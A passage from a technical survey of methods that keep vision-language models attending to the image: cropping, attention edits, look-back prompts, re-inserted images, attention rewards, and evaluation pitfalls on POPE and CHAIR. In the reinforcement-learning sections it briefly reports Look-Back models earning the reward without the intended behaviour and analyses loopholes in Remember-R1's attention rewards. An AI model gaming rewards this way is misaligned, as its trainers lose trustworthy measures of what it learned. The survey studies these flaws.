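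Fourth, the method crops the window from the original photograph, inserts it into the reasoning as a second image, and adds the words "Looking at this region again,". The model then continues reasoning. This happens at most once per question, and if the entropy never crosses the threshold, the method doesn't change the answer.

### Results, and the effect of cleaning the map

Zhang, Martin and colleagues tested ten models on V*, HR-Bench at 4K and 8K, and MME-RealWorld-Lite, which has questions about high-resolution photographs, satellite images, diagrams and driving scenes. Accuracy rose in 39 of the 40 model-benchmark pairs, by 4.3 points on average, and the gain was statistically significant in 25. The average gain was 5.0 points on V* and HR-Bench and 2.1 on MME-RealWorld-Lite.

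Cropping also makes some right answers wrong, which the averages obscure. On V* and HR-Bench, the second look corrected 1,997 wrong answers and turned 1,181 right ones wrong. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the models sample their words at random and the text after the crop can diverge.

To measure the effect of sinks, they repeated the test on the seven models outside the Gemma-4 family, this time with crops chosen from the raw map. Over those 28 pairs, crops from the cleaned map gained 4.1 points and crops from the raw map gained 2.9. In the table below, a hit means the crop contained the centre of a target box, and gains are in percentage points.

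| Model | V* hits, raw map (%) | V* hits, cleaned map (%) | V* gain, raw | V* gain, cleaned | HR-Bench 8K gain, raw | HR-Bench 8K gain, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22 | 90 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 8 | 89 | −2.1 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 82 | 76 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 80 | 88 | 7.3 | 8.9 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 81 | 81 | 9.9 | 10.5 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
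| InternVL3-8B | 91 | 91 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Pixtral-12B | 13 | 38 | 4.2 | 7.3 | 0.6 | 3.1 |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the raw crop missed the target 78% of the time and the cleaned crop 10%. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the raw map was no better than chance, which is about 11% for a window covering a ninth of the picture. The raw crops in these two models therefore serve as an approximate control for cropping the wrong place. Over the two models' eight pairs, cropping with the raw map gained 0.7 points on average and cropping with the cleaned map gained 3.3, so most of the benefit depends on cropping the right place. In models with few or no sinks, cleaning makes little difference.

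The value of waiting for an uncertain token is less clear. In six of the ten models, the trigger fired on more than 90% of questions on every benchmark, which is nearly the same as always inserting a crop. Zhang, Martin and colleagues didn't compare the trigger with inserting a crop at a random step or at the start, so the results support the crop and the cleaned map but provide little evidence about the timing.

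### Why crops help more after the image has shrunk

Cropping helps more when the software had to shrink the original image. Qwen3-VL accepts up to 12.8 megapixels, and the median HR-Bench 8K image has 39, so each side shrinks to 57% of its length. A label 96 pixels wide shrinks to 55 pixels, which is fewer than two visual tokens at 32 pixels per token. A crop of one ninth of the original has 4.3 megapixels and fits at full size, so the label keeps all 96 pixels and spans three tokens. The median V* image has 3.4 megapixels and fits without shrinking. If the software encodes a crop of it at the crop's own size, the label gets the same pixels and the same number of tokens, and the model gains only a second copy of that region without its surroundings.

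The crop in this explanation adds both pixels and tokens. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* They collected 2,753 questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B or InternVL3-8B answered wrongly at first, wrongly with a random crop, and correctly with a crop of the true region. For each question, they kept the first image fixed and varied only the second. One version enlarged the pixels the encoder had already received, which adds tokens but no information.

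Even when the first image had one-seventeenth as many pixels as the original, enlarging the relevant region using only that image's pixels corrected 47% to 73% of the errors that a crop repairs, depending on the model and benchmark. Enlarging a random region corrected 1% to 3%. Correcting 23% to 50% of the errors required new pixels from the original, compared with 12% to 23% when the first image kept a quarter of the original's pixels. Lost detail therefore matters more as images shrink, but many of these errors come from spreading an object over too few tokens.

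Enlarging the crop kept improving accuracy on objects until each side was 6 to 12 times its size in the first image. On text, accuracy levelled off at 4 times, and further enlargement reduced it. On V* images at full resolution, where a crop adds no pixels, the two Qwen models still gained 11 to 15 points from an enlarged crop of the true region. The re-look added 1.6 to 3.7 points to Qwen3-VL models on V*. It selected its own region and used a wider window, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but enlarging its crop is an obvious thing to try.

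### Steering and cropping on the same errors

Ge and colleagues also tested ways of emphasising the region without re-encoding it, which makes their study the closest thing to a direct comparison of steering and cropping. One version repeated the region's existing visual tokens. Another deleted every visual token outside the region, which is roughly equivalent to steering with an unlimited penalty at every layer. The table gives the percentage of errors each version corrected on V* and on ZoomBench, a test of small details, with the result for a random region in brackets.

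| Second look | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region's existing tokens repeated | 4 (1) | 9 (4) | 8 (1) |
| All other visual tokens deleted | 14 (6) | 21 (15) | 27 (16) |
| Old pixels encoded again at the same size | 20 (2) | 27 (4) | 21 (2) |
| Old pixels enlarged | 67 (1) | 65 (2) | 74 (2) |

Deleting the tokens that compete with the relevant region for attention corrected only 6 to 11 points more errors than doing the same with a random region. Enlarging the region's existing pixels corrected 63 to 72 points more. When a small object occupies two or three tokens, those tokens apparently don't hold the answer in a form the decoder can use, and giving them more attention doesn't change their content.

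The comparison's design favours cropping because the set contains only errors that a crop can repair. Steering might correct others, such as errors about large objects that the encoder represented well. Steering also takes less compute, since it adds no visual tokens, while a re-look processes the prompt a second time and encodes another image. For small details, though, the evidence favours enlarging a crop and showing it beside the whole image, which keeps the context needed for questions about relations. In the larger Qwen3-VL models and Pixtral-12B, the attention map needs cleaning before it is used to choose the region.

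## Keeping the image in use during long answers

Steering and cropping usually pick a region before the answer begins, or once while the model is writing it. In a long answer, attention to the image fades as the text grows, and the relevant part of the image changes from sentence to sentence. Some fixes strengthen certain visual tokens while the model is writing, or insert a prompt to look at the image again. Others put the image into the context a second time, add a learned correction to the attention layer, or train the model to keep attending to the image. Several of these fixes raise attention to the image much more than they raise accuracy.

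### Strengthening patches whose attention has just risen

The most direct remedy is to raise every attention score assigned to the image. *Paying More Attention to Image* (Liu, Zheng and Chen, 2024) does this in proportion to the size of each score and also changes how the model chooses its words. *Visual Attention Never Fades* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with its own, SPARC, on LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of COCO photographs. The comparison uses precision, the percentage of mentioned objects that are in the picture, and recall, the percentage of objects in the picture that the description mentions.

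| Method | Precision | Recall | Descriptions with an absent object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 79.5 | 54.0 |
| All image attention raised | 90.6 | 72.4 | 34.9 |
| SPARC | 87.7 | 80.0 | 51.5 |

Raising attention to all image patches removes many false objects from descriptions, but the descriptions also omit more real ones. Jung and colleagues think this is because the largest increases go to patches that already have the most attention, including sinks. With this method, the attention map stayed nearly the same from one word to the next, and sinks gained attention relative to other patches.

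SPARC instead looks for patches whose attention has just jumped. For visual token $j$ at step $i$, it compares the attention $a_{i,j}$ at one layer (layer 20 in LLaVA-1.5) with a running average $\tilde a$ of earlier steps:

$$\tilde a_{i-1,j} = 0.1\,\tilde a_{i-2,j} + 0.9\,a_{i-1,j}, \qquad r_{i,j} = \frac{a_{i,j} - \tilde a_{i-1,j}}{\tilde a_{i-1,j}}$$

SPARC selects an image token if $r$, the relative increase in its attention over its recent level, exceeds 1.5, which means that attention has reached more than 2.5 times that level. A sink that holds 5% of the attention at every step has an $r$ of 0, so SPARC does not select it. A patch of the knife whose attention rises from 0.1% to 0.3% as the model writes "knife" has an $r$ of 2, so SPARC selects it.

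Each time SPARC selects an image token, it multiplies that token's stored value vectors by 1.1 in all layers. The increases compound, so ten selections scale the vectors by about 2.6. This counteracts the decline in attention to the image, but the factor never goes back down, so if the model describes a knife early and a wall later, the knife keeps its extra weight.

SPARC raised LLaVA-1.5's score on IIW-400, a set of detailed descriptions, from 56.4 to 61.5. The score is GPT-4o's rating of how well the model's description matches a human one. Jung and colleagues also used IIW-400 to compare settings, so the gain of 3.4 points on a second dataset, DOCCI, is a fairer estimate. Qwen2-VL-7B, which started at about 79 on both datasets, gained only 1.4 points on each. The results depend heavily on the settings. Lowering the selection threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 reduced LLaVA-1.5's score to 52.0,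 below that of the unedited model.

Jung and colleagues report that SPARC flattens the decline in attention to the image. But multiplying a value vector doesn't change any attention weight in that layer, because the weights depend only on queries and keys. The plotted attention probably includes the multiplier, which would raise the curve automatically. The precision and recall figures are better evidence that the method works. SPARC adds almost no computation, but it mainly helps with errors late in an answer, and more than half of the descriptions still contained a false object.

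### Prompts that send the model back to the image

Bi, Bellos and colleagues (2025), in *When to Think and When to Look*, leave the model's computation alone and insert text into its reasoning. They first needed to know which words depend on the image. For each word of a reasoning trace, they measured perplexity, which for a single token is 1 divided by its probability, with the real image, with an image of random noise and with no image:

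$$\Delta_{\text{content}} = \text{PPL}_{\text{real}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{noise}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{presence}} = \text{PPL}_{\text{noise}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{none}}$$

If the model gives "cup" a probability of 0.5 with the real image and 0.05 with noise, $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ is 2 − 20 = −18, so the word depends heavily on what the picture shows. Sharp dips like this recurred throughout the reasoning in correct answers and were rarer and shallower in wrong ones.

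Bi and colleagues compiled two lists from these measurements. One contains pause phrases, taken from steps where the model reacts to the presence of an image but not to its content, plus markers of hesitation such as "hmm" and "wait". The other contains look-back phrases that coincided with strong dependence on the image in correct answers. While the model reasons, the method uses simple text matching to detect a pause phrase and then inserts a look-back phrase such as "Looking back at the image". It does this at most once within a set number of tokens and never in the final answer. The method is called uncertainty-guided, but it doesn't measure uncertainty as the model runs. A version that did gave similar results.

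On MMMU, the reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL improved from 67.0% to 69.7% at 4B, from 70.3% to 73.0% at 8B and from 75.3% to 81.7% at 32B. They also generated 34% to 43% fewer tokens. Shorter reasoning alone doesn't explain the gains, because three methods that only cut reasoning short lowered the 4B model's score to between 53.3% and 63.3%. Bi and colleagues collected the phrases on MMMU itself, which may have inflated these gains, but the models also gained 1.2 to 5.2 points on five other benchmarks.

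The evidence that timing matters is weaker. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 51.1% to 59.1% with the phrases inserted at fixed intervals, 59.3% without insertions, and 61.6% with the trigger. The last two figures match the paper's results for Design questions rather than for MMMU as a whole, so the comparison may cover only one subject. InternVL3.5 scored higher with one of the five fixed schedules (60.4%) than with the trigger (59.2%).

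### Whether a model that says it is checking does so

Look-back prompts assume that a sentence about looking at the image makes the model use it. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying* tests this assumption by swapping each image for a similar-looking one with a different correct answer, which annotators made with an image generator. The researchers then append a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning and let it continue.

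In a second version of the test, the user sends the request to check as a new message after the model's reasoning. The table gives accuracy on the new image in percent.

| Model | New image alone | After the model's own remark | After the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, standard | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, standard | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
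| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

Models did about equally well on both versions when they saw each one alone, so the new images weren't the problem. Ten different phrasings gave similar results, so the wording wasn't the problem either. Swapping the image at points where the model had written such a remark unprompted gave equal or lower accuracy. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers kept more of the earlier reasoning, which suggests that the model relies more on what it has already written than on the image.

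The model's own remarks clearly raised attention to the image, though less than the user's requests did, and the paper describes them as failing to raise it substantially. At layer 21 of the 8B reasoning model, average image attention over 100 tokens rose from 2.5% to 5.0% after the model's own remark, and from 1.8% to 6.5% after the user's request. To test whether the shortfall in attention caused the errors, the researchers doubled the attention weights on the image in every layer and head after the swap. The reasoning model's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8%, recovering nearly half of the loss. This is some of the best evidence that low attention to the image can cause wrong answers, at least when the text and the image disagree.

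In ordinary use, the model's earlier text usually describes the current image, so relying on it does no harm unless the first reading was wrong. This may be why look-back phrases helped Bi and colleagues' models, even though similar phrases failed in the swap test. A modest rise in attention to the image could be enough to catch a small misreading but not to overturn several paragraphs of consistent reasoning about another image. Bi and colleagues also chose phrases that had accompanied real use of the image, whereas the swap test used generic ones. Running the swap test with their phrases would show which difference matters.

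### Putting the image back into the context

*Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* proposes Take-along Visual Conditioning (TVC), which inserts the image's visual tokens again at the midpoint of the reasoning, after a sentence such as "Let me see the image again". This way, the model doesn't have to attend to an image thousands of tokens earlier.

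The motivation came from testing QVQ-72B on MathVista questions, excluding the 30.9% that it could answer without the image. Removing the image halfway through the reasoning lowered accuracy only from 43.1% to 40.9%, while removing it at the start lowered accuracy by about 20 points. This shows that the model made little use of the image in the second half, but not that using it more would have helped. Inserting the image again tests that more directly.

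TVC fine-tunes Qwen2-VL on about 200,000 long reasoning examples written by QVQ-72B, with the image inserted again at the midpoint of each. When the trained model answers a question, TVC shrinks the visual tokens by averaging each four-by-four block, resets the stored computation, and adds the smaller copy of the image to the end of the reasoning so far. The table shows the effects of these steps separately for the 7B model, as average percentage scores over three mathematics benchmarks.

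| Version of Qwen2-VL-7B | Average |
|---|---|
| Original | 33.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the reasoning examples only | 38.3 |
| Image inserted again only when answering | 41.0 |
| Image inserted again only in training | 41.4 |
| Both | 43.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for nearly half of the 9.3-point gain. Returning to the image adds another 4.9 points, and 3.1 of those appear even when the model isn't shown the image a second time while answering. Training on examples that return to the image therefore seems to teach a behavior that persists without the extra copy. TVC's evidence is about accuracy, so it doesn't establish that attention to the image stayed higher.

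Averaging keeps the extra copy of the image small. LLaVA's 576 visual tokens would shrink to 36, and a 4K photograph that takes up 12,200 tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B would shrink to about 760. Without averaging, each new copy of that photograph would add another 12,200 tokens for the model to process. Averaging did not lower the score on mathematics diagrams, which was 43.1% without it and 43.2% with it. It would probably hurt on small text, because each of LLaVA's averaged tokens would cover 56 by 56 pixels. For such questions, it is better to spend the added tokens on a crop at full resolution.

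A second copy also raises the share of attention the image would get if attention were uniform. After 100 prompt tokens and 1,000 generated tokens, that share is 34% with one copy of the image's 576 tokens and 51% with two. A higher image attention share after a full-size copy is therefore partly due to the extra image tokens.

### A learned correction inside the attention layer

*RAVE* changes the attention computation itself. In each layer it learns two vectors, which turn every query and every key into a single number, $s^q_i$ and $s^k_j$. If $z_{i,j}$ is the usual score between the current token $i$ and a visual token $j$, the new score is

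$$z'_{i,j} = z_{i,j} + \tanh\left(s^q_i\, s^k_j\right)$$

RAVE doesn't change the scores for text tokens. It computes the two numbers before the model adds position information, so distance from the image doesn't affect them directly. It applies the correction in a quarter of the heads, both while the model processes the question and while it generates the answer.

RAVE's added term lies between −1 and 1, so it can change the ratio between two patches' weights by a factor of at most $e^2$, or 7.4. A sink with 100 times the attention of a knife patch would still have at least 13.5 times as much. Each patch has only one number, so within one head the correction ranks the patches in the same order for every query, or in exactly the reverse order. It is therefore better suited to reducing attention to the same background patches than to raising attention to the knife for one question and the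 cup for another.

To isolate the effect of RAVE, the researchers trained otherwise identical models from Mistral-7B with and without it. The table shows accuracy, along with attention to the image at the first and last generated tokens, all in percent. Attention was measured on 20 examples per group.

| Tasks | Image attention, first token | Image attention, last token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
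| Reading text, charts and documents | 24.8 → 39.6 | 20.9 → 34.7 | 32.2 → 36.3 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 12.8 → 26.1 | 12.3 → 25.3 | 25.1 → 25.9 |

RAVE increases attention to the image throughout the answer, but that attention still falls as the answer goes on. On the reading tasks, it fell by 3.9 points over the answer in the standard model and by 4.9 points with RAVE. On the reasoning tasks, image attention doubled with RAVE, but accuracy rose by less than a point.

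The correction can directly account for less than half of the measured rise of 13 to 15 points in average image share. It adds at most 1 to the visual scores, which raises a head's image share by at most 24 points (from 38% to 62%). Only a quarter of the heads are corrected, so the average over all heads can rise by at most 6 points. The rest of the rise must come from indirect effects, such as the model's other weights adapting to the correction during training.

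Applying RAVE to every head risks giving the image too much weight. Attention to the image is taken from the text, and a step in a calculation may depend on a number that the model wrote two lines earlier. With all heads corrected, the model scored 23.6% on MathVista, below both the default version (25.4%) and the standard model (24.6%). It also scored below the standard model on MMMU (29.8% against 30.6%), but it stayed well above it on the text-reading benchmarks. Differences of about a point between separately trained models may be chance, but the pattern fits the idea that reasoning suffers before reading does.

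The standard model in this comparison is weak, scoring 23% on a chart benchmark where Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 80%. When the researchers continued training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its average was only 1.0 point higher with RAVE (65.0%) than without it (64.0%). RAVE made training take about 10% longer and evaluation 17% longer, although a more efficient implementation could reduce that.

### Training against early decay

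Yuan and colleagues attribute most of the loss in performance to early decay in image attention, which interrupts the model while it is still gathering evidence, and to the concentration of attention on sinks. Most other remedies are based on the assumption that the damage happens late in the answer. Yuan and colleagues' method, LASER, continues training an existing model to control both how image attention changes over the answer and how it spreads over the image.

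The claim about early decay fits the deletion test by Sammani and Deligiannis, in which removing the image early hurt performance on reasoning problems far more than removing it late. If the model extracts most of the visual information it uses while generating the first few hundred words, preserving attention to the image during that period should matter more than restoring it at the end.

The claim about sinks has less support. Forcing the sinks' attention onto other patches did not help newer models, although training could use the freed attention in ways that a fixed model can't. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) also finds that several VLMs concentrate attention along the border of the image, a bias that could remain if a method removes only sinks. Training the same model with each half of LASER separately would show how much each cause contributes.

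### Rewarding attention directly

*Remember-R1* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for using the image while it reasons. During reinforcement learning, the model writes eight answers to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One reward is for a correct final answer, and three others depend on the reasoning. To compute those three, Chen and colleagues had a larger model list the visible objects and attributes in 38,657 training examples and draw boxes around the evidence, and people checked the results.

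The coverage reward counts how many of the listed keywords appear in the answer, and gives more credit the later each one last appears. The persistence reward compares the image attention share at the end of the answer, $\mu_{\text{end}}$, with the share at the start, $\mu_{\text{start}}$. The focus reward averages $R_t$, the in-image share of the boxed regions at step $t$, with more weight on later steps:

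$$r_{\text{persist}} = 1 + \mu_{\text{end}} - \mu_{\text{start}}, \qquad r_{\text{focus}} = \frac{\sum_t t\,R_t}{\sum_t t}$$

A model can get each of these three rewards without using the image better. A model that gives the image 20% of its attention at first and 8% at the end gets a persistence reward of 0.88, while one that gives it 5% throughout gets 1.00, even though it attended to the image less at every step. Yuan and colleagues' diagnosis would call for the opposite. The focus reward does not depend on how much total attention the image receives, and a model can get the coverage reward by repeating the keywords in its last sentence. These loopholes matter most when all eight answers are right or all are wrong, because the correctness reward is then the same for each and the other three alone decide which answers training favours.

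Both attention rewards also measure attention only in the last decoder layer. Sammani and Deligiannis found that attention to the image is strongest in the middle layers and weak in the last ones throughout the answer. Training could therefore change the attention that the rewards measure without changing the middle layers.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with different combinations of rewards. The last column gives the model's average score on seven benchmarks of reasoning, general ability and perception.

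| Rewards used in training | MathVista (%) | Seven-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.9 | 52.4 |
| Correct answer only | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| All except persistence | 62.2 | 56.5 |
| All except coverage | 62.0 | 55.9 |
| All except focus | 61.7 | 55.5 |
| All | 65.5 | 57.6 |

Adding all three extra rewards raises the average score by 2.8 points over ordinary training on correct answers, and attention to the image falls more slowly as the answer grows. The persistence reward, which targets this decline directly, contributes the least to the score. Without it, attention declined noticeably faster, but the average score fell by only 1.1 points, compared with 2.1 points without the focus reward. Where the model attends seems to matter more than how well it sustains attention to the image. The method adds no overhead when the model answers, which is its main advantage over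 inserting the image again.

Chen and colleagues also ran TVC's 7B model and got 62.1% on MathVista, compared with 68.1% in TVC's own paper. Gaps of a few points between methods from different papers are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

*Look-Back* (2025) trains a model to write a special marker when it should return to the image, either to check a detail midway or to review a finished solution. Models triggered the marker unreliably and learned to earn the reward without the intended behaviour. To prevent this, *Look-Back* first fine-tunes the model on worked examples of both kinds of return, then applies reinforcement learning.

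Attention to the image can also rise without being rewarded. In *Anchoring What Matters* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded only final answers raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention to the image. *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision* reports a correlation of 0.96 between attention to the image and reasoning performance across models. Early training on text-only reasoning raised attention to the image, whereas early training on reasoning about images did not. One explanation is that better reasoners consult the image more, so their attention is partly a result of their skill. Rewarding attention would then reproduce an effect of good reasoning without necessarily improving the reasoning, which may explain why the persistence reward changed the attention curve more than the answers.

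## How to check that a fix worked

Attention to the image can rise while the answers barely change, so a better attention curve doesn't prove that a fix worked. A higher benchmark score doesn't prove it either, because the prompt, the scoring and the choice of settings can each move a score by more than most fixes do. A careful check takes these steps in order:

1. Run the unedited model again with the same prompt, image size, decoding and scoring as the edited one.
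2. Choose layers, heads and strengths on separate questions, then keep them fixed.
3. Compare the fix with a random edit of the same size.
4. Count the answers that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong.
5. Check that attention moved as intended, and that the corrected answers are the ones where it moved.
6. Measure the added computing time and the effect on other tasks.

### One model, several baselines

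The table shows POPE results for the unedited LLaVA-1.5-7B. F1 combines the fraction of the model's "yes" answers that are correct with the fraction of present objects that get a "yes". Greedy decoding always chooses the most likely next word.

| Study | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | Questions | Prompt and decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 84.8 | 85.9 | 27,000, on photographs from COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA | Not stated |
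| Xi and colleagues | 74.4 | not reported | 9,000 | Default chat template, up to 1,024 new tokens |
| Song and Yoo | 72.7 | 69.3 | "Official protocol", subset not stated | Greedy, prompt not stated |
| Zhu and colleagues | 78.4 and 76.1 | not reported | A-OKVQA and GQA parts, scored separately | Greedy, yes-or-no answers |

The highest and lowest scores are 12 points apart. By comparison, VAR gained 1.1 points on POPE, Xi and colleagues' noise gained 0.6, and SAGE with its layer fixed in advance gained 0.4.

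The gap probably comes from the prompt, the decoding or the way the software extracts "yes" or "no" from the answer, rather than from different photographs. A model allowed to write 1,024 tokens, for example, can answer in a sentence from which the software extracts the wrong answer. Different photographs are a less likely cause because, if the A-OKVQA and GQA parts also scored 78.4 and 76.1 in Kang and colleagues' set-up, the COCO part would have needed 99.9% to bring the average to 84.8.

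A fix tested against a low baseline may only be correcting a problem in the set-up, so it helps to find the cause of the low score first.

### POPE rewards a change in how often the model says yes

Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are in the picture. Let $r$ be the fraction of present objects that get a "yes" and $f$ the fraction of absent objects that get one. Accuracy $A$ and F1 $F$ are then

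$$A = \frac{r + 1 - f}{2}, \qquad F = \frac{2r}{r + f + 1}$$

Solving for the two rates gives

$$r = \frac{F(1-A)}{1-F}, \qquad f = r + 1 - 2A$$

so a reader can recover them from any paper that reports both scores. The last column of the table below is $d' = z(r) - z(f)$, a standard measure from signal detection theory, in which $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. It measures how well the answers separate present objects from absent ones, whichever answer the model favours.

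| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | "Yes" to present objects (%) | "Yes" to absent objects (%) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, unedited | 84.8 | 85.9 | 93 | 23 | 2.19 |
| With VAR | 85.9 | 86.5 | 91 | 19 | 2.20 |
| Song and Yoo, unedited | 72.7 | 69.3 | 62 | 16 | 1.28 |
| With SAGE, best layer | 73.6 | 73.0 | 71 | 24 | 1.27 |

The same model answers "yes" too often in one set-up and "no" too often in the other. VAR made "yes" answers less likely and SAGE made them more likely, so each corrected the bias of its own baseline, but $d'$ hardly changed in either case. A shift towards "no" that raises accuracy in the first set-up would probably lower it in the second.

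These rates are estimates that assume each paper computed both scores over the same balanced questions, and SAGE's two best scores may come from different layers. The rates also concern only POPE, so VAR's gains on VizWiz, whose questions are open-ended, need another explanation. Still, a POPE result is hard to interpret without the two "yes" rates.

### The dispute over contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding favours words that a clear image supports more than a distorted one does. It is the best-known method whose POPE gains are doubtful. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, trace its improvement to two side effects. The first is that it crudely shifts the output in one direction, which helps whenever the unedited model leans the other way.

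The second comes from the adaptive plausibility constraint, a rule in contrastive decoding that keeps only words whose probability is at least some fraction, such as 0.1, of the most likely word's. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.92 and "no" 0.08. Random sampling would produce "no" 8% of the time. With a fraction of 0.1, the constraint removes "no", because 0.08 is below 0.092, so the answer is always "yes". On such questions the constraint turns random sampling into greedy decoding, which would raise the score without any contrast between images.

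To test this, Yin and colleagues built methods designed to raise scores without reducing hallucination and compared them with contrastive decoding. They conclude that contrastive decoding's gains on POPE have nothing to do with reducing hallucination. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) extends the critique to free-form text. It reports that the contrastive adjustment strengthens hallucinated object words as often as it weakens them, and that replacing the adjustment with Gaussian noise gives the same or better scores.

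Other groups' results fit this explanation for POPE. Kang and colleagues found that contrastive decoding raised F1 from 85.9 to 87.3, while Song and Yoo, who used greedy decoding in every run, found that it lost 0.2 points. But in the same greedy runs, contrastive decoding gained 6.8 points on TextVQA and 2.4 on GQA. A switch from sampling to greedy decoding can't explain those gains, so the critique is strongest for yes-or-no tests of hallucination.

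The same check applies to attention edits. If a method changes how the model picks its words, the baseline needs that change too.

### CHAIR rewards shorter descriptions

Of CHAIR's two scores, the share of descriptions with at least one absent object depends more strongly on length. If each mentioned object has an independent probability $q$ of being wrong, a description that mentions $n$ objects contains an error with probability

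$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

When $q$ is 15%, this is 39% for three objects and 62% for six. A method that makes the model stop earlier therefore lowers the score without improving its perception.

Description length may also explain why baselines differ. For the unedited LLaVA-1.5-7B, 45.0% of descriptions mentioned an absent object in Kang and colleagues' study, 51.0% in the EVAS study and 54.0% in the SPARC study. The share of mentioned objects that were absent was almost the same in all three, at 14.7% to 15.3%. By the formula, about one extra object per description would produce the difference between 45.0% and 54.0%.

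The per-object score is less sensitive to length, but length still affects it. Yang, Cui and colleagues found that, averaged over eight models, 58% of hallucinated objects came in the second half of the description, so ending a description early can remove more false objects than true ones. A CHAIR result needs to be reported with the average length and recall. Comparing both models' descriptions after cutting them to the same number of words is a further check.

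### Settings chosen on the test questions

Song and Yoo picked the best layer for each benchmark. For LLaVA-1.5-13B with a CLIP mask, that was layer 17 on TextVQA, layer 3 on POPE and layer 20 on GQA. They measured how much choosing the layer this way adds to the score in a test with LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Benchmark | Gain with the best layer (points) | Gain with layer 24, fixed in advance (points) |
|---|---|---|
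| TextVQA | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| GQA | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| POPE, F1 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| MMVP, image pairs | 2.2 | 0.1 |

The large gains remain when the layer is fixed, but the small ones nearly disappear. Chance alone can produce gains as small as these. If an edit had no real effect and each layer's score differed randomly from the baseline with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 32 independent layers would still show an average gain of about 1 point. Neighbouring layers probably give similar results, which would make this gain smaller.

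VAR's separate thresholds for three types of task are a milder case, but a deployed model receives questions without a label for their type.

Zhu and colleagues chose SHRINK's strength on validation questions and reported accuracy on separate test questions. POPE has several questions about each photograph, so they put all the questions about an image in either the validation set or the test set. Finer tuning doesn't automatically improve accuracy on questions that weren't used for tuning. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, choosing a strength for each benchmark worked slightly worse than using one strength for all.

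Competing methods need the same tuning. When Zhu and colleagues compared their key edit with GIFT, a method that strengthens attention to salient tokens, they tuned GIFT's strength on the same validation questions. GIFT then beat the key edit by 1.2 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged over three hallucination tests.

### Controls and paired answers

A random control should match the fix in everything except its target, as a random mask of the same size does for steering. When Kang and colleagues blocked attention to visual sinks, their control blocked the same number of random tokens but drew new ones at every layer, whereas the sinks stay largely the same from layer to layer. With eight random tokens at each of 31 layers, the control would block about 35% of LLaVA's 576 visual tokens in at least one layer. This may be why blocking so few random tokens appeared to matter so much. Kang and colleagues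 mention the inconsistency across layers as a limitation.

One random control is also too few. In Zhu and colleagues' test, shrinking each of three random directions changed Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average over nine benchmarks by between −0.76 and +0.41 points. A fix that gains 0.4 points on that model therefore does no better than the best of the three random edits.

The next step is to compare answers question by question. If a fix corrects $b$ answers and spoils $c$ out of $n$, the gain and its approximate standard error are

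$$\text{gain} = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b + c}}{n}$$

Suppose a fix raises accuracy by 1 percentage point on 1,000 questions. If it corrected 15 answers and spoiled 5, the standard error of the gain is 0.45 points, and the gain is probably real. If it corrected 110 and spoiled 100, the standard error is 1.45 points, and the gain could easily be chance.

In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 1.3 points on MMStar and 1.2 on VSR, each with 1,222 test questions, but only the VSR gain was statistically significant. They ran each question three times with matched random seeds and estimated the uncertainty by resampling the questions 10,000 times. They also corrected for having tested five models, since more tests make a chance gain more likely.

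### Attention, cost and harm

A test of whether a fix changed the model's attention should run the model with and without the fix on the same answer text, as Zhu and colleagues did. Otherwise, a shorter answer alone would raise the share of attention on the image.

Averages may not show whether attention and accuracy changed on the same questions, so it helps to group the questions by how much attention to the target rose. If the fix works as claimed, most of the corrected answers should be in the groups with the largest rise. A similar correction rate in every group would suggest another cause, such as a change in how often the model answers "yes".

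Fixes differ in how much computation they add. Contrastive decoding runs the model twice for every word. SAGE runs an outside image model once per question. SHRINK computes attention a second time in the heads it edits, but leaves the stored keys and values unchanged. Time per answer is a better measure than time per word, because a fix can also change the length of answers.

A higher average can hide lower scores on particular tasks. SHRINK raised Gemma-3-4B's average but lowered its accuracy on VG-QA, a test of spatial relations, by a statistically significant 1.5 points. With a DINOv3 mask, SAGE raised InternVL3-2B's TextVQA score by 25.9 points but lowered its MME score by about 16, even though Song and Yoo had picked the best layer for each. Tests should therefore cover general questions, reading, counting and long descriptions, whichever of these the fix targets.
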